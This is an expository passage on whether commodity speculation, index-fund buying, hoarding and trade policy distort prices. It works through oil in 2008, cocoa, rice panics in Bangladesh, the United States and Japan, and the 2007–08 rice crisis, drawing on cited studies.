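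In *Testimony of Michael W. Masters* (2008), the hedge fund manager told a US Senate committee that index investors were one of the main causes of high food and energy prices, and perhaps the main one. The money tracking commodity indices had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, while the 25 commodities in those indices had risen 183 percent in price on average. Index investors decide to put, say, 2 percent of their money into commodities and then buy at any price, whereas an ordinary speculator who thinks wheat is too expensive sells it. Masters called the index investors' buying "virtual hoarding".

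Others estimated the size of the effect. Masters and a colleague calculated that index money had added nearly $33 to the price of a barrel of oil (Snow, 2008). Sanders and Irwin (2015) quote an oil analyst who told Congress in June 2008 that oil should cost no more than $60, when it cost over $135. If such claims were right, the price contained little information about present or expected shortages.

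Masters compared the growth in China's yearly oil use over five years, 920 million barrels, with the growth in index investors' holdings of petroleum futures, 848 million barrels. But China burned its extra barrels and needed them again the next year. The funds had built up their contracts over the whole five years, and they took no oil off the market. Every futures contract also has a seller, who has promised to deliver the same oil.

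### The inventory test

Buying futures can still raise the spot price indirectly, by giving merchants a reason to store. In the earlier wheat example, a harvest of 100 million tonnes sells for $200 a tonne, storage costs $10 a tonne and interest is 5 percent. Everyone expects normal harvests, so nobody stores wheat. Then index funds push next year's futures price up to $260.

As before, merchants can lock in a profit by storing wheat and selling futures, and they keep buying until today's price reaches about $238 and the profit disappears. At that price people eat only 90.6 million tonnes, and the other 9.4 million stay in the silos. To keep the price at $238 the following year, merchants must hold back another 9.4 million tonnes. In the table, the funds keep the price there for three years and then leave.

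| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Eaten | Left in store | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funds | 100 | 100 | 0 | $200 |
| 1 | 100 | 90.6 | 9.4 | $238 |
| 2 | 100 | 90.6 | 18.8 | $238 |
| 3 | 100 | 90.6 | 28.2 | $238 |
| 4 (funds gone) | 100 | 116.3 | 11.9 | $135 |

Each year the funds agree to pay $260 for wheat that turns out to be worth $238, and the $22 difference covers the merchants' storage and interest costs. When the funds stop buying, the surplus pushes the price far below $200.

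When speculators hold a price up, people use less than farmers produce, and stocks grow for as long as the price stays high. If the price soars and stocks don't grow, the cause is probably something other than speculation. If the price and stocks both rise, the cause is uncertain, because merchants also store more when they correctly expect a shortage.

### Oil before the 2008 peak

Knittel and Pindyck (2013), in *The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation*, tested whether speculation could explain the rise in the oil price from about $60 in 2007 to about $130 in 2008. Americans were using about 540 million barrels a month. They assumed that a 10 percent higher price would cut use, and raise supply including imports, by about 2 percent each. If speculation alone had raised the price, supply at $130 would have been about 630 million barrels a month and use about 463 million, so stocks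 would have had to grow by about 168 million barrels a month. American companies held only 286 million barrels, so their stocks would have doubled in less than two months. In fact, their stocks fell by 28 million barrels during 2007 and rose by 55 million during 2008.

They also calculated how much of each three-month price change between 1999 and 2012 could be due to speculation, given the changes in inventories. Without speculation, the average price would have been $55.34 instead of $55.37, and the peak would have been slightly higher. They used only American figures, partly because data for the rest of the world are poor.

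A war or other event can also reduce stocks and so hide the effect of speculation. Kilian and Murphy (2011), in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market*, tried to separate the causes, using monthly data on world oil production, economic activity, the real oil price and stocks from 1973 to 2009. A loss of production should raise the price and weaken the economy, a boom should raise the price while the economy grows, and speculative buying should raise both the price and stocks. Kilian and Murphy generated 5 million versions of a statistical model and kept the 14 that fitted these patterns and had plausible responses to price.

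According to the results, growth in the world economy caused almost all of the rise in oil prices between 2003 and mid-2008. Buying in anticipation mattered much more in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, and in 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and traders feared that it would attack Saudi Arabia. Speculation moved the price in those years because people expected a shortage, which is what should happen if the price contains a forecast.

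Kilian and Murphy had to estimate world oil inventories by scaling up the American figures. Kilian and Lee, in *Quantifying the Speculative Component in the Real Price of Oil*, compared two measures of world inventories and found that speculative demand had added between $5 and $14 to the price of a barrel in mid-2008. That estimate is well below Masters's $33, even though it includes buying by oil companies and refiners as well as any effect of index funds.

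### When stocks need not rise

The test depends on people using less when the price goes up. Suppose wheat consumers are much less flexible, so the price rises by $20 instead of $4 for every million tonnes merchants withhold. Merchants then need to store only 1.9 million tonnes to raise the price from $200 to $238. If consumers didn't respond at all, the price could rise without any increase in stocks.

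For oil, this exception does not seem large enough to explain 2008. Kilian and Murphy estimated that a 10 percent price rise reduces oil use by 2.6 percent in the short run, about four times the usual estimate. But even with the usual estimate and no extra production, the same calculation for 2007–08 implies that American stocks would have had to grow by about 26 million barrels a month, enough to double them within a year.

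The exception matters more for grain because people are so reluctant to eat less of it. In the example with inflexible consumers, the hidden surplus is less than 2 percent of the harvest, and the gap between the FAO's and the USDA's estimates of world wheat stocks is several times larger. Nobody could reliably find a surplus that small in such figures, so the test is much weaker for world wheat than for American oil.

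Oil owners can also speculate by leaving oil in the ground, where inventory figures don't include it. Knittel and Pindyck looked for signs of this in the United States. If companies had been delaying new wells, they would have used fewer drilling rigs. But rig use in the Gulf of Mexico was roughly level from 2004 to 2007 and rose in early 2008 as oil became more expensive. American production, which had been declining for years, levelled out before the price peaked. These checks do not cover OPEC's members, who had more oil to hold back. In Kilian and Murphy's model, withheld oil would count as a loss of supply, and such losses raised the price only slightly between 2003 and 2008.

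### Do the funds' purchases move futures prices?

The inventory test examines whether futures prices affect spot prices. *Effects of index-fund investing on commodity futures prices* (Hamilton and Wu, 2012) tests the earlier step, whether index buying affects futures prices. If heavy index buying creates a risk premium for those who sell to the funds, futures prices should tend to fall as delivery approaches, and large index holdings should predict losses for buyers of futures.

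Hamilton and Wu tested whether weekly index holdings in 12 farm commodities predicted the price change over the following week, from April 2006 to January 2012. Neither the size of the holdings nor their change over thirteen weeks helped predict that price change for any of the 12. The latest weekly change in holdings helped only for cotton, and one success in 12 could easily be luck.

Funds that track the two main indices sell their expiring contracts and buy the next ones between the fifth and tenth working days of the month, on a published schedule. If these orders moved prices, the old contract should fall and the new one rise on those days, but Hamilton and Wu found no consistent pattern of this kind. Irwin and Sanders (2012), in *Testing the Masters Hypothesis in commodity futures markets*, used official quarterly figures for 19 markets, including energy, and found very little evidence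 that index holdings affected either returns or how much prices varied.

Oil seemed to be an exception. The economist Kenneth Singleton found that changes in index holdings over thirteen weeks predicted oil futures prices between 2006 and January 2010. There were no weekly figures for index holdings of oil, so Singleton used Masters's method to infer them from the funds' holdings of soybean oil, Kansas wheat and cattle. Hamilton and Wu reproduced the result, but over the next two years its forecasts were worse than assuming no price change (an average squared error of 24.0 against 22.0). The same holdings of wheat and cattle also appeared to predict American share prices up to January 2010, probably because the holdings, oil prices and share prices all collapsed and recovered at about the same time during the financial crisis.

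Weekly tests are better evidence against sudden distortions than against slow ones, which would be hard to detect. If index buying had doubled a price over five years, it would have added less than 0.3 percent a week on average, while the oil futures price typically moved by almost 5 percent a week in 2010 and 2011.

The size of the funds is also a poor guide to prices. According to *Financial investments and commodity prices* (2021), index investment reached $319 billion in 2019, more than Masters's figure for March 2008. But American crude cost less than half of its 2008 record throughout 2019.

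### When buyers learn from the price

All these inventory tests assume that factories buy less copper when copper gets more expensive. Sockin and Xiong (2013), in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, question this assumption. Companies can't observe the strength of the world economy directly, so they look for signs of it, such as the price of copper or oil. Cheng and Xiong (2014) note that many people have used the futures prices of crude oil, copper and soybeans as barometers of the world economy.

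Suppose a factory makes 1,000 electric fans a month and the copper price rises. The extra cost alone would lead it to cut production to 950. But copper prices usually rise when the world economy is strong, so the owner expects more orders and adds 80 fans. The factory then makes 1,030 and buys more copper than before. If the price rose only because pension funds were buying futures, the owner was wrong to expect more orders, but copper use still goes up and no surplus appears in the warehouses. The inventory test then wrongly indicates that speculators did not raise the price.

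In Sockin and Xiong's model, each producer has a little private information about world demand and trades on it, so the futures price combines their information. Financial traders also buy and sell for other reasons, and producers can't see how much of the price is due to them. Producers can therefore mistake the effect of financial trading for a change in demand, and this error affects both the spot price and how much of the commodity they buy. The later spot price does not clear up the confusion, because it also reflects surprises in supply.

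Sockin and Xiong think this could explain the first half of 2008. Oil rose by more than 40 percent between January and July, although the United States was already in recession. Reliable figures on emerging economies were scarce, and investors were moving money out of falling share markets and into commodities. Producers may have taken the rising prices as evidence that the economies of China and its neighbours were stronger than they were. Even the European Central Bank raised interest rates in 2008, partly because of expensive oil, just before a severe recession.

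This explanation is possible, but Sockin and Xiong do not test it. Knittel and Pindyck knew of no evidence that the effect was important in practice. It also seems less plausible for food than for metals and oil, since a rise in wheat futures gives a baker little reason to bake more bread. If the mechanism is right, limiting speculators' holdings may not help much. In the model, producers stop making the mistake once they can see the financial traders' positions.

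### Prices that move together

Tang and Xiong (2012), whose work Hamilton and Wu review, found other evidence against the funds. After about 2004, the prices of commodities in the main indices moved more closely together than the prices of those outside them. This could make the wheat price a less reliable forecast of scarcity. If investors sell their whole index because they need cash, the price of wheat falls along with the price of oil, even if the outlook for wheat supply and demand hasn't changed.

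Growth in China and the financial crisis would also have made many prices move together. Knittel and Pindyck found a correlation of at least 0.52 between monthly changes in the prices of oil and tin, and tin is not among the 25 commodities on Masters's list. World growth less easily explains why commodities in the indices moved together more than others did, unless the indices contain more of the goods that growing economies need. Even if index investors caused this extra correlation, it would not show that prices were too high on average, because selling the whole list lowers prices just as buying it raises them.

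Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Sovich (2019), in *The Economic Impact of Index Investing*, found that after index investment took off around 2004, firms that used index commodities made worse production decisions, had 6 percent higher costs and earned 40 percent lower profits. A 6 percent rise in costs can cut profits by 40 percent. For example, if a firm has sales of $100 million and costs of $87 million, the rise reduces its profit from $13 million to $7.8 million. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that index investing made prices less informative, which led managers who relied on them to make mistakes.

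Chinese demand was also raising the cost of many of the same materials in the same years, so a manufacturer that uses copper would have lost profits even if prices had not misled it. The 40 percent fall in profits is the strongest evidence that distorted prices do harm, but it is a lot to attribute to less informative prices.

*Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?* found that futures predicted no worse when prices were rising than when they were falling. This is evidence against distortion, because if uninformed investors joining a boom had made prices less informative, we would expect futures to predict worse in booms.

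Most researchers agree that buying futures does not by itself use up any grain or oil, and most tests reject the claim that index funds caused the bulk of the 2003–08 boom. Researchers disagree about smaller and shorter effects, especially in early 2008. Kilian and Lee's estimate of $5 to $14 a barrel is compatible with some role for speculation, while Knittel and Pindyck found almost none. If Sockin and Xiong are right, neither method would detect the whole effect.

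### The cocoa surge

In a more recent case, cocoa rose from about $2,600 a tonne in New York at the start of 2023 to more than $12,000 in December 2024, then lost about half of its peak value by the end of 2025. Hedge funds had bet heavily on the rise in 2023, so their trading was an obvious possible cause.

Low cocoa stocks suggest that a present shortage raised prices, rather than speculation. Ivory Coast and Ghana grow more than half of the world's cocoa, and bad weather and plant disease reduced their harvests. World production fell by more than a tenth in the 2023/24 season, and stocks fell to their lowest level relative to use in over four decades. If speculators had been holding the price up through storage, stocks would have grown. Cocoa for later delivery was also much cheaper than cocoa for immediate delivery (steep backwardation), so merchants had a strong reason to sell what they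 had.

Speculators may have affected the peak by leaving the market. As prices swung more widely in 2024, the exchange demanded larger deposits from traders, and many of them closed their positions. With fewer traders to take the other side of a trade, each order probably moved the price further. The price may then have risen higher than the shortage warranted because there was too little speculation.

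Cocoa trees take several years to bear fruit, so farmers could not respond quickly to the high price by planting more. But the weather improved, chocolate makers used less cocoa, and the price fell. The spot price in December 2024 was therefore a very poor forecast. Futures prices correctly implied a fall, since cocoa for later delivery was already much cheaper.

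## Does hoarding reveal a shortage or create one?

Speculators in cocoa futures rarely own any cocoa, but hoarders take goods off the market, so stocks grow somewhere, perhaps in a warehouse or a kitchen cupboard. The inventory test can't show whether the hoarders are right, because stocks grow whether people correctly expect a shortage or only fear one.

### When the shortage does not come

In the wheat example, news of a poor harvest led merchants to store 7.3 million tonnes, which they expected to sell for about $251 a tonne the next year. Suppose the news was wrong and farmers harvest a normal 100 million tonnes. The stored grain raises the supply to 107.3 million tonnes, and the price falls to about $176 a tonne. Merchants lose about $75 a tonne, and consumers have eaten less in the first year to save grain for a shortage that didn't happen. During that first year, the price, the stocks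 and the futures curve were the same as if the news had been true.

Adam Smith thought that merchants would usually judge well how long to hold grain. Ó Gráda (2005), in *Markets and Famines in Pre-Industrial Europe*, summarizes the argument that merchants do best by spreading a poor harvest evenly over the year, and that those who hold grain too long have to sell at a loss. The agronomist Arthur Young also defended grain merchants, but did not fully trust their estimates of the harvest and called for a national agricultural census.

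### How panic buying feeds itself

Shops hold only a few weeks' supply, so a small change in shopping habits can empty them. Suppose 1,000 households each eat 5 kilograms of rice a month. The shops have 2,500 kilograms on their shelves and receive another 1,250 each week, the amount people normally buy. One week, half of the households buy an extra 5-kilogram bag. The shelves are empty by the end of the week, although nobody has eaten more rice and deliveries have not changed. Other households then see the empty shelves and buy extra rice as soon as they can find it.

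A rising price can have the same effect. Suppose a bag of rice goes from $10 to $12. A shopper who expects the price to return to $10 buys less and waits. A shopper who expects it to rise another 20 percent, to $14.40, buys a second bag today to save $2.40. If enough people do the same, the higher price increases purchases, which can push the price up again.

*Hoard Behavior and Commodity Bubbles* (Hong, de Paula and Singh, 2015) models a household that can buy rice now at a known price or later at an unknown one. If today's price has no effect on what the household expects, a higher price leads it to store less. If a higher price today sufficiently raises the household's estimate of how expensive rice could become, it stores more. Fear of empty shelves works in the same way, because a good that nobody can buy is like one with an infinitely high price. Panic buying can therefore start before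 prices change.

### Bangladesh in 1974

Famine struck Bangladesh from September to November 1974. According to *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999), inflation had been pushing people into poverty since 1972, because wages rose more slowly than prices. Floods then destroyed rural jobs while the price of food soared.

Ravallion (1985), in *The Performance of Rice Markets in Bangladesh during the 1974 Famine*, found that rice had become more expensive than the later supply justified. In Ó Gráda's summary, merchants badly underestimated a harvest that turned out to be normal, and prices then fell as fast as they had risen. Ravallion concluded that the extra deaths were "in no small measure, the effect of a speculative crisis".

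The floods made a bad harvest plausible, and a single wrong forecast does not prove that traders were careless. However, Ó Gráda sees evidence in the work of Ravallion, Sen and others that speculators tend to be too pessimistic after a poor harvest. Ravallion also found significant obstacles to trade between the capital, Dhaka, and the areas that supplied it, so the price in Dhaka could be high even if there was rice elsewhere.

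*Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (Quddus and Becker, 2000) used weekly prices to test a different explanation, a price bubble. In a bubble, people pay more for rice than the expected harvest justifies because they expect to resell it for even more. Suppose rice is worth $200 a tonne on the harvest outlook but costs $250. Holding it still makes sense for a trader who expects the extra $50 to grow at least as fast as the interest on it. If everyone expects this, the price rises as predicted, even though no one has misjudged the harvest.

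Their tests "lend some credence" to the idea that speculation produced such bubbles and contributed directly to the famine. The cautious wording is appropriate because researchers can't see what traders expected, so a price that rises ahead of a feared flood or a cancelled grain shipment may look like a bubble.

Bangladesh had another severe flood in 1998, which covered two-thirds of the country at its peak and destroyed more than 2 million tonnes of rice, about 10 percent of a year's consumption. But no major food crisis followed. *Public policy, food markets, and household coping strategies in Bangladesh* attributes this to food aid for poor households and to large private imports, which the government had made possible by opening up trade in the early 1990s. Rice prices stayed steady despite the loss, whereas in 1974 an exaggerated fear of shortage had sent them soaring. Traders have little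 reason to pay panic prices when they know that ships can bring in rice within weeks.

### Merchants in older famines

People in many famines have blamed grain merchants. Ó Gráda tested this accusation on famines in France (1693–94 and 1709–10), Ireland (the late 1840s) and Finland (1867–68), which together killed about 3 million people.

One test for hoarding uses the normal seasonal pattern of prices. Grain is usually cheapest just after the harvest and becomes more expensive until the next one, because storage costs money. If farmers and merchants hold back grain in the autumn of a bad year, the autumn price jumps. The rise from then until early summer should be smaller than usual, because the grain they held back comes on sale. Ó Gráda found that the rise was larger than usual.

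| Place and crop | Average rise, September to June | Rise in famine years |
|---|---|---|
| Toulouse, wheat | 7% | 53% (1693/94), 109% (1708/09) |
| Pontoise, near Paris, wheat | 8% | 40% (1693/94), 243% (1708/09) |
| Uusimaa, Finland, rye | 8% | 32% (1867/68) |
| Mikkeli, Finland, rye | 14% | 44% (1867/68) |

The few sales records support this. A large farm near Paris sold more of its grain in the early months of the 1693/94 season than in normal years. In Cork, Ireland, traders sold potatoes faster than usual after the blight arrived, apparently because they feared the potatoes would rot.

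Ó Gráda also checked whether trade between towns broke down. During the famines, prices in different French towns and Finnish provinces moved together at least as closely as in ordinary years. In Ireland, oat prices in Cork made more than half of their adjustment to a price change in Dublin within two weeks. Ó Gráda concludes that markets worked reasonably well but the harvest failures were large enough to overwhelm them. As Sen argued, working markets can still harm the poor by moving grain away from people who can't pay for it.

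The seasonal test is weaker for France than the table suggests. French wheat prices varied so much that rises like those of 1693/94 were not extraordinary. The steep rise in 1708/09 probably also reflects the severe winter, which came months after the September starting point and ruined the next crop. The test would miss any hoarding that began after the freeze. Ó Gráda accepts that the results make early hoarding less likely but do not rule it out. He thinks the question of why markets worked so much better in these famines than in some twentieth-century famines in Asia and Africa is largely unsettled.

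In a later survey, *Making Famine History*, Ó Gráda (2007) accepts that panics and badly working markets can make a famine worse, but finds little evidence of famines in which the food supply had not fallen.

### American shoppers in 2008

The United States exports more rice than it imports, and its rice crop did not fail in 2008. But after India and other exporters restricted their sales, the world price rose from about $400 a tonne at the end of 2007 to more than $1,000 in early May 2008. Between late 2007 and May 2008, American shop prices also rose, by about 30 percent for the smallest bags and nearly 75 percent for the largest. Walmart, Costco and Sam's Club rationed rice.

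Hong and colleagues tracked individual families' purchases using data from more than 100,000 American households that had agreed to scan the barcode of every grocery item they bought. The study used about 44,000 households that bought rice at some point between 2007 and 2009. In a normal April, the typical household bought 13 ounces of rice. In April 2008 it bought 19.7 ounces, 51 percent more, and in May about 30 percent more than usual. After adjusting for each household's habits and recent purchases, the researchers estimated that the increase was close to 70 percent in both months.

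Asian American households, many of whom eat rice as a staple, normally bought about 49 ounces of rice a month and roughly doubled their purchases. Income made no clear difference. Households that had gone longer without buying rice, and so probably had less at home, increased their purchases more. Many households bought rice for the first time in those months and never bought it again. These households had no reason to follow rice prices, so Hong and colleagues think they copied other shoppers or reacted to the news. One shopper in New York's Chinatown, where a 50-pound bag cost $32 to $38, told the *New York Times* about buying 100 pounds, despite having rice at home, in case the price rose to $50 a bag.

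In ordinary months, households bought less rice when the price rose. In April and May 2008 this pattern reversed, and counties with the largest price increases had the most hoarding. To check that local buying had not caused the price increases, Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of the price that followed the world market, and got similar results. Sales of noodles, dumplings and spaghetti did not rise unusually, so people were not stocking up on food in general.

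The run ended when a new supply appeared. Japan held surplus rice bought from the United States under a trade agreement and could not resell it without American consent. When news leaked in late May that the United States would allow the resale, the world price fell immediately. American shop prices stopped rising but did not fall, so families who had stocked up early did not lose money. In July and August households bought less rice than usual, though the drop was smaller than the earlier increase.

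This is good evidence that rising prices can cause hoarding, but much weaker evidence that hoarding raised prices, an effect Hong and colleagues did not estimate. Shop prices were already going up in March, before most households bought extra rice. The American price did contain information about a present shortage, but in countries that depended on imports, such as the Philippines.

### Japan from 2024 to 2026

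Japan had panic buying of rice, a real shortfall and then a surplus within two years. The table compares the average supermarket price of 5 kilograms of rice with what officials and traders thought at the time.

| When | Price | Official or trade view |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About ¥2,000 | The ministry expects demand to keep falling |
| Summer 2024 | Rising, with empty shelves | The ministry blames panic buying |
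| Early 2025 | Almost double | The ministry says 210,000 tonnes are missing in distribution |
| July 2025 | About ¥3,500 | The ministry is about to accept that supply fell short |
| November 2025 | About ¥4,200 | Traders expect lower prices |
| January 2026 | ¥4,416, a record | The 2025 harvest has exceeded demand |
| November 2026 | ¥2,816 | Private stocks are at a record |

In August 2024 Japan's government warned of a possible major earthquake, and many families bought extra rice. The agriculture ministry blamed this buying for the empty shelves and expected the new harvest to refill them in September. The ministry also had a legal reason to hold back its emergency stocks, because the law allowed releases to cover shortages caused by falling production, according to Jiji Press' *Rice Prices Remain High in Japan Even after Stockpile Releases* (2026).

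But prices kept rising after the harvest. In February 2025 the ministry announced that it would release 210,000 tonnes from its emergency stocks. It said that farmers had grown 180,000 tonnes more than the year before, but that 210,000 tonnes had disappeared somewhere between farms and shops. By mid-2025 it acknowledged that supply had been about 320,000 tonnes short. In Friday Digital's *Rice Prices Keep Climbing for a Third Week*, the agricultural economist Kazunuki Oizumi calls the crisis man-made. By his figures, the 2022 and 2023 harvests fell short by 210,000 and 440,000 tonnes, and private stocks in June 2024 were 400,000 tonnes lower than a year earlier.

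Godo and Yamauchi (2025), in *Japan reaps the consequences of flawed rice policies*, disagree that production was the cause. They say Japan had grown plenty of rice, and blame media coverage of the summer heat, panic buying after the earthquake warning, speculation, and a rigid rice system with missing markets.

The earthquake warning explains why shelves emptied so quickly, but not why rice still cost almost twice as much the next spring, long after families had filled their cupboards. Harvest figures were also misleading because, in the heat of 2023, each tonne of brown rice gave less white rice, so people needed a larger harvest to eat the same amount. Inoue explains in *Rice at a Crossroads* that foreign tourists and households also bought more than the ministry had forecast.

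The shortfall of 320,000 tonnes was less than 5 percent of the roughly 7 million tonnes of rice that Japan uses in a year, but a shortfall that small could have raised the price sharply even without panic. When world wheat stocks were almost gone in 1972/73, a fall in production of less than 2 percent was enough to double the price. Rigid distribution and competition among dealers probably made Japan's price rise worse, but there was a real underlying shortage.

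In the autumn of 2024 the price of rice therefore contained information that officials lacked. Each wholesaler knew it could not get enough and offered more, though none knew the national total. But dealers hiding rice would also have raised the price, so other evidence was needed to tell a real shortage from hoarding. Yamashita (2025), in *An Economic Analysis of a Turmoil Caused by Rice Shortage*, cited poor milling yields and higher demand to argue in January 2025 that the shortage was real, about half a year before the ministry accepted it.

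A year later the price was the worse guide. Jiji Press' *Japan Rice Price Outlook Index Falls in Nov* (2025) reported that a monthly survey of producers, wholesalers and retailers gave an index of 32 for the next three months, even lower than in June. Higher numbers mean that more people expect prices to rise. The respondents could see that the harvest was larger and that stocks would grow. Yet Jiji Press' *Japan's Average Rice Price Hits New Record High* (2026) reported that the supermarket price reached its record in the first week of January.

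According to the storage argument, traders who expect lower prices should sell at once and bring today's price down. One reason they did not is that farm cooperatives had sharply raised their advance payments to farmers for the 2025 crop. Jiji Press' *Japan Rice Price Falls below 4,000 Yen for 1st Time* (2026) attributes that autumn's price increase to these payments. Shops had bought expensive rice and were probably slow to sell it at a loss. News On Japan's *Serious Rice Surplus as Last Year's Stock Remains* reports that one retailer still had more than seven tonnes of it in September 2026, though it would normally have sold out by March.

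The price then fell almost all year. By August some supermarkets were selling new rice for less than old rice, and cooperatives in Niigata and Hokkaido had cut their advance payments by about 40 percent, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). On 6 November the ministry reported an average of ¥2,816 for 5 kilograms, which ended an 11-week fall and was ¥1,419 less than a year earlier (日本時事新聞, *スーパーの米5キロ2816円、費用の指標と同額に 参院委で新米の価格逆転を質疑*, 2026). That price is still about 40 percent higher than in early 2024, but it equals the official estimate of the cost of growing, processing and selling the rice.

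### Signs that tell a shortage from a panic

The easiest sign to observe is how long prices stay high. Families have limited space and soon stop buying, so the American run lasted about two months. When prices stay high for much longer, as they did in Japan, household panic is unlikely to be the main reason. Merchants have warehouses and can hold out longer, so their mistakes could still keep prices high for several months.

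Another sign is whether the missing grain reappears. After a panic, families eat what they stored and buy less, or merchants rush to sell, but after a real shortage no grain reappears because people have already eaten it. If Japanese dealers had been hiding 210,000 tonnes of rice in early 2025, it should have reached the market as the next harvest approached, but the ministry eventually accepted that there had been too little rice.

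Stocks found later can show that a shortage was imaginary only if they come from a crop that had been harvested by then. At the end of September 2026, private companies in Japan held 2.55 million tonnes of rice, the most on record, including 1.05 million tonnes from the 2025 crop (日本時事新聞's *米の民間在庫、9月末255万トンで最高水準 新米の契約は前年の54％にとどまる* (2026)). The 2025 crop was grown after the 2024 shortage, so the stocks left from it show that the price was too high in the winter of 2025/26, but not that the shortage was imaginary.

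Prices in neighbouring markets can show whether a problem is local. If a whole region is short of grain and merchants can move it freely, prices should rise everywhere and the gaps between towns stay close to the cost of transport. Ó Gráda compares two African droughts of the early 1980s using the coefficient of variation, which measures the spread of prices between places relative to their average. In Botswana, where shops competed freely, the coefficient fell from 0.07 to 0.05 as maize meal became more expensive. In Kenya, which restricted trade between districts, it rose from 0.15 to 0.45. A price that jumps in only one town may reflect local hoarding or a blocked road, so an analyst needs to know whether lorries are getting through.

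Foreign prices would have given little indication of the shortage in Japan. Japan charges a tariff of ¥341 a kilogram on rice imported outside a quota, or ¥1,705 on a 5-kilogram bag, so the domestic price could rise far above the world price before imports became profitable.

The next harvest gives the clearest evidence of whether hoarding created a shortage, but it comes late. Japan's 2024 harvest was larger than the previous one and prices still rose, which gave officials good reason by that autumn to doubt that panic buying was the main cause. The 2025 harvest exceeded demand, but the supermarket price did not start falling steadily until February 2026. Someone who relied on that price would have learned of the surplus about three months after the traders in the November survey did.

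## How do government policies change what a price says?

Japan's tariff on imported rice kept the world price from reflecting the Japanese shortage. Other policies can hide a shortage at home, cause one abroad or postpone one for years, so interpreting a price requires knowing which policies are in force.

### Price caps and subsidies

Suppose a government caps the price of wheat at $200 a tonne and the harvest is only 80 million tonnes. Without the cap, wheat would cost $280. At $200 people want to buy 100 million tonnes, so a fifth of demand is unmet. The official price is the same as after a normal harvest, and the shortage appears as queues, empty shelves and rationing. If wheat costs $280 across the border, smugglers can make up to $80 a tonne, and the grain they take out makes the shortage worse. The price on the illegal market is then a better guide to scarcity than the official one.

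With a subsidy, buyers also see a low price, but the government pays the difference and the cost appears in its budget. India sells cheap grain to poorer families through ration shops. *Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton 2009) describes how the government left ration prices unchanged for seven years while it enlarged the rations and paid farmers more. Sales of subsidised rice and wheat rose from 14.8 million tonnes in 2000/01 to 37.4 million in 2007/08, and the yearly cost rose from $3.0 billion to $8.6 billion. Some of the demand was fraudulent, and sales at first fell by 4.4 million tonnes when officials cancelled 6.5 million bogus ration cards. The ration price reflected neither the growth in sales and cost nor the fraud.

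### Two exporters and an importer

An export ban lowers the price at home and raises it abroad. Suppose that in each of three countries the price of a tonne of wheat is $600 minus $12 for every million tonnes people there eat. Exporters A and B each harvest 40 million tonnes, and the importer harvests 10 million. If trade is free and transport costs nothing, each country eats 30 million tonnes and pays $240 a tonne. If A bans exports, its price falls to $120, while the price in B and the importing country rises to $300.

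| | Price in A | Price in B | Price in the importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| A bans exports | $120 | $300 | $300 |
| A and B ban exports | $120 | $120 | $480 |

When A bans exports, its people eat all 40 million tonnes and the price there halves to $120. B and the importer share the other 50 million and pay $300. B's shoppers are now angry too, so its government also bans exports, which leaves the importer with only its own harvest. The three countries still have 90 million tonnes between them, but anyone judging the harvest from one country's price could infer a disaster from the importer's or a glut from A's. The lower price also gives A's farmers less reason to plant wheat, so the ban may cause a real shortage later.

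Importers can add to the problem by cutting tariffs or subsidising purchases. Their shoppers then see less of the price rise and don't eat less, so the world price has to rise further to reduce consumption. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare this to a stadium crowd that stands up to see better. Research has found that governments let roughly half of any change in the world price of rice and wheat reach their own markets. At that rate, a bad harvest raises the world price twice as much as it would if they let the whole change through.

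### The rice crisis of 2007–08

According to Slayton, a specialist in the rice trade, the rice crisis began when India's government wanted to import less wheat before a series of elections and kept rice at home to fill the gap in its ration shops. In October 2007 it banned all rice exports except basmati, an expensive aromatic rice. It soon replaced the ban with minimum export prices far above what foreigners were paying, and on 1 April 2008 it banned exports again. Vietnam stopped new export sales, and Cambodia and Egypt imposed bans. India and Vietnam had supplied 34 percent of the world's rice exports in 2007.

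Thailand, the largest exporter, imposed no restrictions, and Poapongsakorn records that it shipped more than 900,000 tonnes a month in the first seven months of 2008. But importers were frightened. The Philippines, the biggest importer, bought through public tenders, in which a state agency announces how much it wants and invites offers, and every other buyer could see the results. In mid-April it asked for 500,000 tonnes but could buy only smaller amounts, according to Global Farmer Network's *Lessons from last year's high rice prices*. Its purchases implied a Thai price of over $700 a tonne in March and $1,100 in April, compared with $375 at the start of the year.

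There had been no crop failure. Slayton and Timmer's *Japan, China and Thailand Can Solve the Rice Crisis* (May 2008) noted that world rice production was at a record and that stocks outside China had been steady for five years. Exports in the first four months of the year were about 20 percent higher than a year earlier. Slayton and Timmer blamed panic and hoarding, and predicted that an unexpected new supply could halve the price.

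Japan had a surplus of 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice, which it usually stored until it was fit only for animals. According to Slayton's chronology, the United States had publicly agreed by the middle of May that Japan could sell this rice abroad. After Japan announced a deal with the Philippines, the world price fell by $200 a tonne within a week, according to *Japan and a Solution to the World Rice Crisis*. KBIA (2011) reports that the announcement was enough to start the fall, and Japan apparently never shipped the rice.

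Slayton and Timmer had lobbied for the Japanese sale, so they had a stake in this account. Other news also arrived in the same weeks. The Philippines scrapped its next tender, Pakistan confirmed it could export another million tonnes, and Vietnam ended its ban in June. Still, Thai rice had fallen to $515 by mid-December, which would be hard to explain if the spring price had reflected a shortage of rice.

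Rice prices in India kept rising after the government restricted exports. Shop prices were 9.6 percent higher than a year earlier when the restrictions began and more than 27 percent higher by July 2008, partly because the government had raised the price it guaranteed to farmers. India kept its export ban into 2009 despite a record crop and government rice stocks 2.7 million tonnes above target, so the length of an export ban is a poor measure of scarcity.

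### How much of the rise came from trade policy?

Martin and Anderson estimated the effect of these policies by comparing prices inside each country with the world price. The domestic price of rice averaged 33 percent above the world price in 2005, mostly because of import barriers, and 28 percent below it in 2008. The ratio of the domestic price to the world price had fallen by 46 percent, and they treat this fall as the push that governments gave to the world price.

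The world price rose by 127 percent over those years. A 46 percent rise from trade policy and a 55 percent rise from other causes would together produce about that increase (1.46 × 1.55 = 2.26). Trade policy accounts for 45 percent of the sum of the two rises. The same method gives about 30 percent for wheat.

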